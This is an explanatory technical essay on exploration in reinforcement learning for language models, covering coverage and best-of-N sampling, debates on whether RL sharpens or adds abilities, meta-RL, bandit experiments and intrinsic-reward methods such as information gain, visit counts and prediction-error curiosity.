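Cov_N is the probability that a response drawn from the data is at least N times as likely under the data as under the model. A lower value is better. For example, if the data give a response a probability of 1/5 and the model gives it 1/1000, the ratio is 200, so the response counts towards Cov_100 but not Cov_1000.

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. If a reliable checker scores each response as a success or failure, best-of-N succeeds exactly when at least one of the N responses does, so its success rate is pass@N. If the model underestimates the probability of good responses by a factor well below N, N draws will usually include one. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. They say RL methods such as GRPO probably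 need some form of coverage too, but that researchers understand this case less well.

Coverage is related to the KL divergence, the part of the expected log-loss that training can remove. The KL divergence is the average of log(π_D / π̂) over the data, whereas Cov_N is the probability that this logarithm is at least log N. A small average limits how often large values can occur:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1), for N > e

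With a KL divergence of 2 nats, the bound guarantees that Cov_1000 is at most 0.34. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require an N of about 1.3 billion. The bound is even weaker for long responses because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the bound is then uninformative until N exceeds 60,000.

Actual coverage can be much better than this. In an artificial graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage at the end of training didn't depend on length.

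The KL divergence depends on how badly the model underestimates each response, while Cov_N measures only how often it does so by a factor of N or more. Suppose one response in 1,000 is of a rare kind. A training set of 500 responses then has a 61% chance of containing none of that kind. If it contains none, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives the rare kind a probability of zero, so its KL divergence is infinite, but its Cov_N is only 0.001.

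Log-loss also penalises poor coverage heavily. If a model underestimates the probability of a recorded response by a factor of at least N, its loss on that response is at least log N higher than the true distribution's. A model that does this often can't be the best fit to a large dataset. Chen and colleagues use this to prove a bound on Cov_N that does not explicitly depend on sequence length. Part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/log N, so coverage improves faster when the later search can draw more samples.

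The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters matches the data distribution exactly and that training finds the best fit. Actual training takes many small steps. In a simplified model, ordinary gradient steps can provably leave coverage dependent on sequence length, and rescaling the gradients provably removes this dependence.

A lower cross-entropy can still go with worse coverage. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, of which only C is correct:

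| | Data | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 60% | 38% | 61.2% |
| Response B | 38% | 60% | 38.8% |
| Response C (correct) | 2% | 2% | 0.01% |
| KL divergence (nats) | – | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| pass@100 | – | 87% | 1% |

Model 2 is the better predictor because it gets the probabilities of the two common responses almost right, but it gives almost no probability to the only response that RL could reward. In the graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence likewise kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did.

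All these results measure coverage relative to the data, so they help with a task only if the data already contain good responses. Chen and colleagues state this assumption. If 10% of the responses in the data are correct, good coverage of the data implies reasonable coverage of correct responses, but it implies nothing about them if the data contain none. For example, a perfect model of the always-A records has Cov_N = 0, the best possible value, for every N above 1, but it never tests arm B. Pretraining can give RL a good starting point for exploration without giving the model any incentive to explore, but only for the kinds of exploration recorded in the data.

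### Solutions with many steps

Even a model that is fairly good at each step of a task may almost never complete the whole task. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If only the final answer is rewarded, RL has nothing to reinforce until one of those rare attempts occurs. If a checker could confirm each step and let the model continue from the last correct one, about 40 single-step attempts would be enough.

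No algorithm can always avoid the long wait when it starts from a poor base model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how the base model affects the amount of computation exploration takes. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes their result as showing that efficient exploration requires a form of coverage. It also proves that when only the outcome is rewarded, any training method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the base model, even if the method adds a bonus for trying unusual responses. These worst-case results don't show how hard a typical problem is.

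A poor base model can also lead RL in the wrong direction. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses models that solve a problem by choosing a sequence of simpler tasks. If the model usually makes mistakes in later steps, a correct early step may not lead to a correct answer often enough for RL to reinforce it. Training can then settle on a worse solution, even when the right combination of tasks is very simple.

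The game with diamonds and hearts has the same structure. Three diamonds always win, but players who choose at random win less often after opening with a diamond than after opening with a heart. RL starting from their policy would at first make opening with a heart more likely. It would favour diamonds only after the later choices had improved enough.

Because probabilities multiply, RL can also make a long solution much more likely by improving each step. If training on simpler problems raises the success rate of each step from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing all 20 steps rises from one in a million to 12%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities by improving sub-tasks the model can already solve until they combine into solutions that the base model lacked. Whether the ability in the 20-step example is new depends partly on the definition, because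 the base model could perform every step but would almost never complete the whole solution.

### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began a dispute over whether pretraining limits what RL can find. It compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate RL run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

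This pattern is called sharpening, because RL concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds fairly often. For example, a base model might solve the two problems in a benchmark 10% and 1% of the time. After RL, it might solve the first 90% of the time and never solve the second. Its pass@1 would rise from 5.5% to 45%, but its pass@256 would fall from 96% to 50%. The model can easily lose the second solution because only 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success on that problem. The other groups give no training signal to preserve the solution while training on other problems changes the same parameters.

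Base models could also catch up by luck, since many attempts give them many chances to guess the right number. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to problems it rarely solved. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school-level questions. Programming problems showed the same overall pattern, and guessing is unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests.

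The RL model's solutions were also among the kinds of text the base model was most likely to write. This evidence is thin, because it covers only two problems with 16 solutions each. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, as did making the RL model's outputs as varied as the base model's, but the base model still overtook the RL model in both cases.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can extend what a model can do if it presents problems in a suitable order. Its criterion, similar to that of Yue and colleagues, is whether the trained model can solve problems that it previously could not solve in the same large number of attempts.

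By this criterion, the 2026 results depend on the model and on how long its responses may be. This table gives pass@256 on competition mathematics from Dilkes and colleagues, and from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*:

| Experiment | Model | Response limit (tokens) | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilkes and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 4,096 | 51.2% | 48.3% |
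| Dilkes and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 4,096 | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 8,192 | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 8,192 | 68.3% | 66.8% |

These differences are small. Each experiment used 120 problems, so the gain for the 4-billion-parameter model in the second row amounts to about one problem, and the loss for the smaller model in the first row is about three or four.

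Response length explains at least part of that gain. Before RL, 21.6% of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 1.2% afterwards, so the model may simply have learned to finish in time. The limit also affected the 1.7-billion-parameter model. RL raised its average pass@1 by 4 percentage points with a limit of 4,096 tokens and by 8 points with a limit of 8,192.

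Dilkes and colleagues also tried to widen the search during RL by adding strategy hints to some prompts, such as a suggestion to look for symmetry. The hints raised the smaller model's pass@256 before RL from 51.2% to 54.4%, so they brought out solutions that the plain prompt rarely produced. Training the model with these hints, and teaching it to give the resulting correct solutions without them, raised its average pass@1 from 24.4% to 25.6%. For the larger model, the hints lowered pass@256 before RL, and training with them didn't help. A hint can therefore extend the search only if the model knows a useful strategy but seldom tries it.

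### What the RL model learned

A model can learn something useful from RL that doesn't show up in its own pass@256. Zhang and colleagues generated text by sampling from a 4-billion-parameter base model, except where the base model and its RL-trained version disagreed about the most likely next token. At those positions, about 4% of the total, they used the RL model's choice.

RL alone had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, and this mixture reached 18.4%. The mixture solved more problems when given many attempts, with a pass@256 of 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance.

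RL had therefore taught the model good choices at a few points and had separately made its solutions less varied. Combining those choices with the base model's variety worked better than either model alone. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove RL created solutions the base model could never produce, because 256 attempts don't show everything a model can do.

Some of the improvement was superficial. Making the base model begin every response with "Alright", as the RL model did, recovered 35% of the gain in pass@1. But making it write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the RL model's habit of checking its work, lowered pass@1 from 10.0% to 4.5%. Checking helps only at the right moment, which the fixed rules didn't identify.

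If RL only made likely responses more likely, a change in sampling should give the same benefit without any training. Zhang and colleagues tested a sampling method that favors likely responses, as if each response's probability had been raised to the fourth power. On an easier mathematics benchmark it recovered 18% to 27% of RL's gain, depending on the model, but on AIME problems it gave no consistent gain. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* cites earlier work in which such sampling matched or beat RL. The method may work better on problems that need shorter responses, because the responses in Zhang and colleagues' AIME test were long, and the method made them more likely to repeat themselves or end without an answer.

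### RL before pretraining is finished

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested how much pretraining RL needs by training a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applying RL to copies saved along the way. RL raised the accuracy of the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18% on school-level word problems. For copies saved at 10 billion tokens or later, RL alone did about as well on pass@1 as fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem and then applying RL.

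Between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some training runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and Bansal and colleagues report the successful ones. Mathematics also made up about a fifth of their pretraining text, which is unusually high. The 4 billion tokens are therefore not a general minimum, even for simple word problems.

On harder competition-style problems, RL alone did worse than fine-tuning followed by RL. When Bansal and colleagues tried to remedy this by increasing the model to 4 billion parameters, it performed better before RL but gained no more from RL. Keeping the smaller model and training it on 10 billion more tokens of mathematical text substantially increased the gain from RL. This fits the coverage principle, since the extra text contained more of the kind of solutions RL needed to find. The base model's pass@k also predicted its pass@k after RL.

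Sampling more attempts did not make up for weaker pretraining. Training with groups of 64 attempts led to about the same final accuracy as training with groups of 5, even on a set of harder problems. The larger groups needed fewer training steps, but each step used far more computation.

Bansal and colleagues found that RL applied directly to a pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they fine-tuned the model on solutions first, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that sharpening results from the earlier fine-tuning, not from RL itself.

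That can't be the full explanation. Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics experiments, as did Zhang and colleagues, and both found that the advantage disappeared with enough attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the RL model still led the 4-billion-parameter base model by 52% to 43% at 64 attempts, and the lead vanished only at 256, so a test that stopped at 32 would have missed it. Bansal and colleagues' results still show that RL can greatly improve a weak model's chances within 32 attempts, which matters in practice because few users would sample hundreds of answers.

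Training on recorded solutions can extend coverage further than RL does. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned their model on about 23 different solutions to each problem, it beat the RL model on pass@8 and pass@32. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The smaller model beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried, including the large numbers at which RL models fell behind. DeepSeek-R1 had gained much of its reasoning ability through RL, so the smaller model learned passively from solutions that another model had found by trial and error.

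## When does rewarding task success make an agent explore?

Even if a model sometimes explores, RL makes exploring more likely only when it leads to more reward. On the machine with one uncertain arm, testing B was worthwhile over ten pulls but not over one. The same calculation works for any task with unknown facts and shows what a training setup needs for task reward alone to teach a model to explore.

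### Beliefs as part of the state

RL theory usually describes a task by its state s, such as the agent's position in a maze. An agent that doesn't know the layout needs more than its position to choose well, because the best move also depends on what it has learned so far. A Bayes-adaptive decision problem therefore adds the agent's belief b, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the value of acting optimally as

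V*(s, b) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, b, a) · V*(s′, b′) ]

- V*(s, b) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s with belief b.
- R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a. In a bandit, where the payouts are uncertain, it is the average payout under b.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.
- P(s′ | s, b, a) is the probability of seeing s′ next. It averages over the possible environments, weighted by b.
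- b′ is the belief after the agent has seen s′ and applied Bayes' rule.

No term in the equation rewards information itself. An informative action is valuable only because it leads to a better b′, which lets the agent choose better actions later. The best policy picks the action with the highest total, so it explores whenever the expected later gain exceeds the immediate loss. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this an elegant solution to the trade-off between exploring and exploiting.

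A game from Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, shows how large the gain can be. The player gets five pulls on a machine with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. Arm 11 pays between 0.1 and 1, and its payout reveals the good arm: 0.2 means arm 2, 0.3 means arm 3, and so on. At the start, arm 11 pays 0.55 on average and each of the others 1.4. With γ = 1, the expected totals are:

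| Strategy | First pull | All five pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Pull arm 11, then the good arm | 0.55 | 20.55 |
| Try one other arm, then pull arm 11 if it wasn't the good one | 1.4 | 17.4 |
| Try the other arms until one pays 5 | 1.4 | 11.0 |

Thompson sampling follows the last strategy. It only pulls arms that would be best in some possible case, so it never pulls arm 11, which is not the best arm in any case. The Bayes-adaptive policy pulls arm 11 first because the equation includes the reward the player can gain later by using what that pull reveals. With only one pull left, the same policy would avoid arm 11.

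The policy is optimal only relative to the agent's initial beliefs, as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) states. An agent certain that arm 11's payouts carried no information would never pull it. Solving the equation exactly is also computationally intractable, as *Reinforcement Learning* notes. Even a bandit with five arms that either win or lose has more than 4 trillion possible tallies of wins and losses after 100 pulls.

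### Training across many tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning avoids solving the equation by training a network on many tasks from the same family. In *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), each trial begins with a new random task, such as a new maze. The agent attempts this task several times, receiving its past actions and rewards as input. It keeps its memory between attempts but loses it when a new trial begins. RL adjusts the network's parameters to maximise the total reward over the whole trial.

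Because the next trial will have a different answer, the network has to learn how to find the answer rather than memorise it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as an implicit need to explore early, so that later attempts earn more. The network's memory takes the place of the belief b, and the mix of training tasks takes the place of the initial beliefs. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the network behaves like the Bayes-optimal policy if training reaches its optimum.

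Wang and colleagues trained a small network this way on the eleven-armed game. Rewarded only with the payouts, it learned to pull arm 11 once and then the good arm for the rest of the game. On ordinary two-armed bandits, their networks beat Thompson sampling and UCB. Without the payouts as input, the networks did no better than chance.

What a network learns depends on its training tasks. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on machines where one arm's chance of winning was always 1 minus the other's, so each pull gave information about both arms. The networks did well on these machines but worse than other networks on machines with unrelated arms.

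Duan and colleagues compared their network with the Gittins index, a method that scores each arm separately and gives the Bayes-optimal choice in bandits with discounted rewards. With five arms and 100 pulls, the network averaged 78.7 wins, compared with 78.3 for an approximate Gittins index and 74.8 for a greedy player. But with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9 wins, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index.

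To find out why, they trained the same kind of network to imitate records of the Gittins player, and it matched that player's results. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but RL training had not produced it.

In randomly generated mazes, the agent had two attempts to reach a hidden target and lost a little reward for every step. Its successful routes in small mazes averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second, so on the second it was using what it had found on the first. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and the results varied greatly between runs.

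### What has to hold

Four conditions follow from the equation and the training method:

- **Unknown facts that vary between tasks.** If arm 3 were the good arm in every game, a network would learn to pull arm 3 and ignore arm 11.
- **Enough remaining steps.** The agent needs time to use what it finds.
- **Memory.** The agent must still have the information when it becomes useful.
- **Credit that reaches the early action.** Training must count the later reward in favour of the action that made it possible.

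*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses a game that requires memory. The agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path, and a wrong step sends it back to the start. The agent can learn from each wrong step where the path doesn't go, but if it forgets, it will make the same mistake again.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, removed such conditions one at a time. They trained Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to estimate the value of each action in a three-armed bandit and in a grid with hazardous holes. In the full setup, a task lasted 30 episodes on average, and the model could see the last 1,024 tokens of its history. In this table, 0 is the score of a random player and 1 that of a player who knows the answer:

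| Setup | Bandit | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Full setup | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| New task after every episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.05 | not tested |
| No credit for rewards in later episodes | about the same | 0.41 |

The results without credit for later episodes are surprising, because an agent trained this way has no incentive to gather information for those episodes. Rentschler and Roberts attribute the bandit result to something like Thompson sampling. The model's choices were almost random when it had little evidence and became more consistent as the evidence grew, so it tried several arms even though it had no incentive to learn about them.

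This kind of exploration works only if promising actions are also informative. A model trained only on immediate reward should never pull arm 11 in Wang and colleagues' game, because that arm always has the lowest expected payout. The experiment also avoided the coverage problem because its training data came from random play, which included every action.

### Single attempts at familiar tasks

RL for language models often fails to meet these conditions. Suppose a developer trains a model to fetch a mug in simulated kitchens, and the mug is nearly always on the counter. Going straight to the counter earns more reward than looking around, and the model can store the mug's location in its parameters. The attempt ends when the model delivers the mug, so it has no further use for knowing what is in the drawers.

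With GRPO, the model makes several attempts in the same kitchen, but it starts each one with no memory of the others. If it finds a mug in a drawer on one attempt, it can't use this discovery on the next, and the first attempt gets no credit for later successes. Exploring the kitchen thoroughly would only use up the model's steps.

Single-attempt training can still reward exploration within the attempt. If the mug's location varies, opening drawers helps the agent find it, and a programming agent may need to reproduce a bug before it can fix it. GRPO also rewards these early actions when the attempt succeeds, because it gives every token in a successful attempt the same weight. But the agent has an incentive to seek only the information that the current task requires.

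### Exploring without a task

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how agents explore after this kind of training. They placed agents in three text-based environments: household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and crafting items from hidden recipes (TextCraft). They gave the agents no task and told them to learn as much as possible about the environment in at most 100 steps.

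The score, Exploration Checkpoint Coverage (ECC), is the share of a list of checkpoints that the agent discovers:

ECC = (number of checkpoints discovered) / (total number of checkpoints)

A checkpoint is a place, an object or a possible action, such as opening a particular drawer. A program extracts the list of checkpoints from the simulator's internal data and checks the agent's record against it by matching text, so no second language model has to judge the result.

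After exploring, each agent wrote a summary of what it had found. Qwen3-4B then attempted ordinary tasks with the summary in its input. The last column shows how much this changed its success rate, in percentage points:

| Explorer | Average ECC | Effect of its summary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task-only RL | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task-only RL | 18.8% | −0.8 |
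| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training on task success made both Qwen models explore less. For Qwen3-4B, coverage fell only slightly in the household environment (from 35.5% to 32.8%) but by about half in the other two. Poor exploration also led to worse results than no exploration, because an incomplete summary gave the next model misleading or useless context.

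The models may still have been able to explore despite the drop. Their RL training always included a goal, so an instruction to explore without one was unfamiliar. In one example, the task-trained model looked around a bedroom once and stopped, although it wrote in its summary that it needed to explore. It may have learned to finish quickly, or it may not have known what to do without a task.

The models' behaviour on ordinary tasks suggests that the problem is broader. In failed attempts, the task-trained model repeated actions 63.4% of the time and sought information only 1.0% of the time. It never recovered from an error. One agent found the mug it was supposed to cool, but it tried to use the fridge from elsewhere in the room and repeated that command until it ran out of steps.

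Ye and colleagues then mixed exploration into training. For every five attempts at a task, the model made one attempt at free exploration, with ECC as the reward. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average success rate over the three environments, with and without a chance to explore before receiving the task:

| RL training | Straight to the task | After exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
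| Task success only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| ECC only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Training on both task success and ECC improved the model even when it had no separate exploration phase, although it had made fewer task attempts than the task-only model. Training on ECC alone more than doubled its success rate, apparently because exploring taught it how the environments work. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with a success rate of 68.4% after task-only training, 70.9% after training on both, and 73.1% when it was trained on both and explored first.

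Going straight to the task, Qwen3-4B improved from 84.6% to 90.5% on household chores but only from 54.9% to 55.2% on science experiments. Ye and colleagues tried six ratios of task attempts to exploration attempts on household chores, and five to one scored best. They report the same scores in their main results, which may therefore slightly overstate the gain on household chores. With five exploration attempts for every task attempt, the model did worse than with no exploration.

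The rise from 77.2% to 79.5% also required extra steps in the environment, which the success rate doesn't measure. These steps would matter if actions were slow, expensive or irreversible. Ye and colleagues note that real environments are often too large to explore fully in advance, and that an agent should ideally explore with its task in mind.

Both trained models were small, and all the environments were text simulations whose internal data supplied the checkpoints. The designers had to list what was worth discovering, which nobody could do for an environment they didn't already understand. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the checkpoints even though this experiment didn't train it on ECC, so large models can learn to explore broadly in other ways. Its training differed from that of the small models in too many ways to show which part was responsible.

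The experiment trained models on single attempts at tasks like those they already knew, where thorough exploration seldom helps, so it doesn't rule out that task reward can teach exploration.

### Rewarding several attempts together

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed the training setup but kept task success as the reward. Their method, LaMer, gives Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and its next attempt has both the reflection and the earlier attempt as input. The total reward that training credits to an action in attempt n is

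G = g + γ · gₙ₊₁ + γ² · gₙ₊₂ + …

where g is the reward from that action to the end of the attempt, gₙ₊₁ is the total reward of the next attempt, and so on. Ordinary RL uses only g. With the default γ of 0.6, an action that fails now but makes the next attempt succeed gets 60% of the credit for a success.

The comparison used the strongest of the ordinary RL methods they tested, with the same number of attempts per training step:

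| Task | First attempt, ordinary RL | First attempt, LaMer | Within three attempts, ordinary RL | Within three attempts, LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Web shopping | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and web shopping, the LaMer model did worse than the ordinary RL model on the first attempt but much better by the third, as we would expect if it gave up some immediate success for information. If a success is worth 1 and γ is 0.6, the Minesweeper results are worth 0.60 per task for LaMer and 0.54 for ordinary RL, so LaMer scores higher on the training objective despite its weaker first attempts.

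But some of the improvement probably comes from learning from accidental mistakes. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the player can see everything, yet the LaMer model improved by 13.5 percentage points between the first and third attempts. It must have corrected its plans instead of discovering hidden facts. Jiang and colleagues also report that the LaMer model's attempts were more varied than the ordinary RL model's. This is weak evidence of exploration, because the untrained model's attempts were the most varied and rarely succeeded.

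Success also depended on the form of the memory. In Minesweeper, the model's success rate within three attempts was 69.5% when its memory held only its earlier moves, 80.5% when it held only its reflections, and 74.4% when it held both. A higher γ did not always help, since 0.9 worked well in Minesweeper but 0.6 was best for the other two tasks.

The training also helped with unfamiliar types of household task. Jiang and colleagues trained models on four types in ALFWorld and tested them on two others. On tasks that involved cooling an object, LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time and ordinary RL 58.1%. On tasks with two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. Training with LaMer took about twice as long, because a model can't start its second attempt before finishing its first.

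### Training against greedy behaviour

Bandit problems easily meet the conditions, because the arms change from game to game and the model can see its earlier results. They can therefore be used to test how much a language model learns to explore when it has a clear incentive to.

Before RL, the models that Schmied and colleagues tested tended to settle on the best of the few arms they had tried. With ten arms and 50 pulls, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters tried four arms on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions tried 6.5. Not knowing a better strategy doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers told the largest model to calculate UCB scores before choosing, it identified the correct arm 87% of the time. But it then pulled that arm in only 21% of those cases, and in 58% it pulled the best arm among those it had already tried.

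Reinforcement learning on the payouts, with a penalty for invalid answers, lowered regret and increased the share of arms the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points. That share fell early in training and rose later. Task reward therefore produced some exploration, but the model still left many arms untried.

The results in *When Greedy Wins* are more favourable to task reward than the paper's title suggests. The paper trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the payouts of 50-round games with five arms. In new 300-round games, the model picked the best arm 79.8% of the time, up from 63.1% before training and close to UCB's 80.6%. In 3 of 64 games, it never picked the best arm again after round 150, and UCB did the same in 3 games.

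The untrained model never abandoned the best arm in this way, but mainly because it kept spreading its choices across the arms. A policy that maximises average reward will sometimes give up on the best arm after bad luck, because checking every arm forever loses more reward than the occasional mistake. The training games also stopped after 50 rounds, with only an estimate used in place of later rewards, so the model never practised playing for 300 rounds.

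Another version of the model received a reward in each round for choosing the same arm as UCB. It abandoned the best arm in 6 of the 64 games, although it picked that arm more often overall (85.7%). In its written reasoning, it changed the UCB formula. UCB's bonus for an arm grows while the player doesn't pull that arm, so the player eventually tries it again. In the model's version, the bonus depended only on how often the model had pulled the arm, so it never grew.

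A smaller Qwen2.5 model, with 3 billion parameters, failed to improve through RL even when each pull earned a score based on the arm's true average instead of a noisy payout. It did learn when UCB's choices were used as demonstrations or to determine the reward. Schmied and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on records of UCB play achieved about the same regret as UCB. They also added a point to the reward each time the model tried a new arm, which increased the share of arms it tried from 50% to 70% and reduced its regret further.

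## How can gathering information be rewarded directly?

Schmied and colleagues gave their model an extra point for each new arm it tried, whatever the arm paid. Researchers call this kind of reward an exploration bonus, or an intrinsic reward. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total as

total reward = task reward + β · bonus

where β sets how much task reward the agent should give up for one unit of bonus. A bonus can encourage exploration where task reward doesn't, for example because the agent has almost never succeeded or because the task ends before it can use what it found. The hard part is deciding what to pay for.

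### Information gain

Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment, a for an action and o for the observation that follows. The expected information gain of a is the mutual information between θ and o:

I(θ; o | a) = H(θ) − E_o[ H(θ | o, a) ]

H is entropy, so this is the agent's present uncertainty about θ minus the uncertainty it expects to have left after seeing the result. An equivalent form is often easier to use:

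I(θ; o | a) = H(o | a) − E_θ[ H(o | θ, a) ]

The first term measures how unpredictable the observation is now. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the agent knew θ.

Suppose an agent can toss a coin that it knows to be fair, or test a switch that is equally likely to always work or never work. The two results are equally unpredictable, each with an entropy of 0.69 nats. But the toss would be just as unpredictable to someone who knew everything about the environment, so its information gain is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. Someone who knew which kind of switch it was could predict the test perfectly, so the test gives 0.69 − 0 = 0.69 nats. A second test gives no further information. If a good switch worked only 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, the first test would give 0.37 nats.

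In the eleven-armed game, arm 11's small payout reveals which of the other ten arms is the good one. Pulling arm 11 gives the agent ln 10 = 2.30 nats of information, while pulling any other arm gives only 0.33. An agent that maximises information gain therefore pulls arm 11, which Thompson sampling never does. But it also pulls arm 11 when only one pull is left and the information is useless, because the formula measures how much the agent learns, not how useful that knowledge is.

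Calculating the information gain exactly requires assigning a probability to every possible environment and updating those probabilities after every observation. According to Hou and colleagues, the usual approximations take a lot of computation and are hard to apply to images. Most bonuses are substitutes that need less computation.

### Counting visits

The simplest substitute pays for whatever the agent has tried least. A common version of the upper confidence bound rule scores arm a as

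average reward of a + √(2 ln t / nₐ)

where t is the number of pulls so far and nₐ is how many of them were of arm a. After 100 pulls, an arm with 4 pulls gets a bonus of 1.52 and one with 90 pulls gets 0.32. If the player ignores the first arm until pull 1,000, its bonus grows to 1.86. In tasks with many states, a typical bonus is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s.

The square root is justified because the error in an average of n noisy results shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But a count doesn't measure how much is left to learn. If we count tests in the same way, the second test of the switch still earns 0.71, although the first one settled the question.

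Counting also fails when almost every observation is new. Two camera images are rarely identical, so nearly every image has a count of one. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the usual remedy is pseudo-counts, which use a density model to estimate how familiar a state is. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that the bonus then depends completely on which states the model treats as similar.

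### Prediction error

Another approach pays the agent for results it predicted badly. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used the bonus

(η/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ(sₜ₊₁) is a list of features that a network computes from the next image, φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is the agent's prediction of those features from the current image and its action, and η is a scaling factor. The network learns its features by predicting, from two successive images, which action the agent took between them. Leaves moving in the wind don't help identify the action, so training doesn't encourage the network to represent them, and the agent gets no bonus for failing to predict them.

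In a 3D maze with a reward only at the goal, at least 270 steps away, an agent with the bonus succeeded every time, while an agent without it never learned to reach the goal. From a starting point 350 steps away, two thirds of the training runs with the bonus achieved a perfect score. Agents with no bonus, or with a bonus for mispredicting raw pixels, never succeeded. When white noise filled 40% of the image, the bonus based on features still worked on the shorter route, but the one based on pixels did much worse.

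With no reward from the game, an agent trained with the same method got through more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It then reached a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. It never crossed the pit, so it never received a bonus for seeing the other side.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as the only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents scored higher than a random player in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on the features used to compute prediction error. One reason is that dying returns the player to a familiar starting point, so a curious agent learns to stay alive. Burda and colleagues also suggest that game designers arrange levels so that players see new things as they progress. The scores are therefore weaker evidence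 about environments that weren't designed as games.

### The noisy-television problem

If an agent earns a bonus for prediction error, a television showing random images will keep it from exploring the rest of a building. The agent can't predict the next image, so it keeps earning the bonus by watching.

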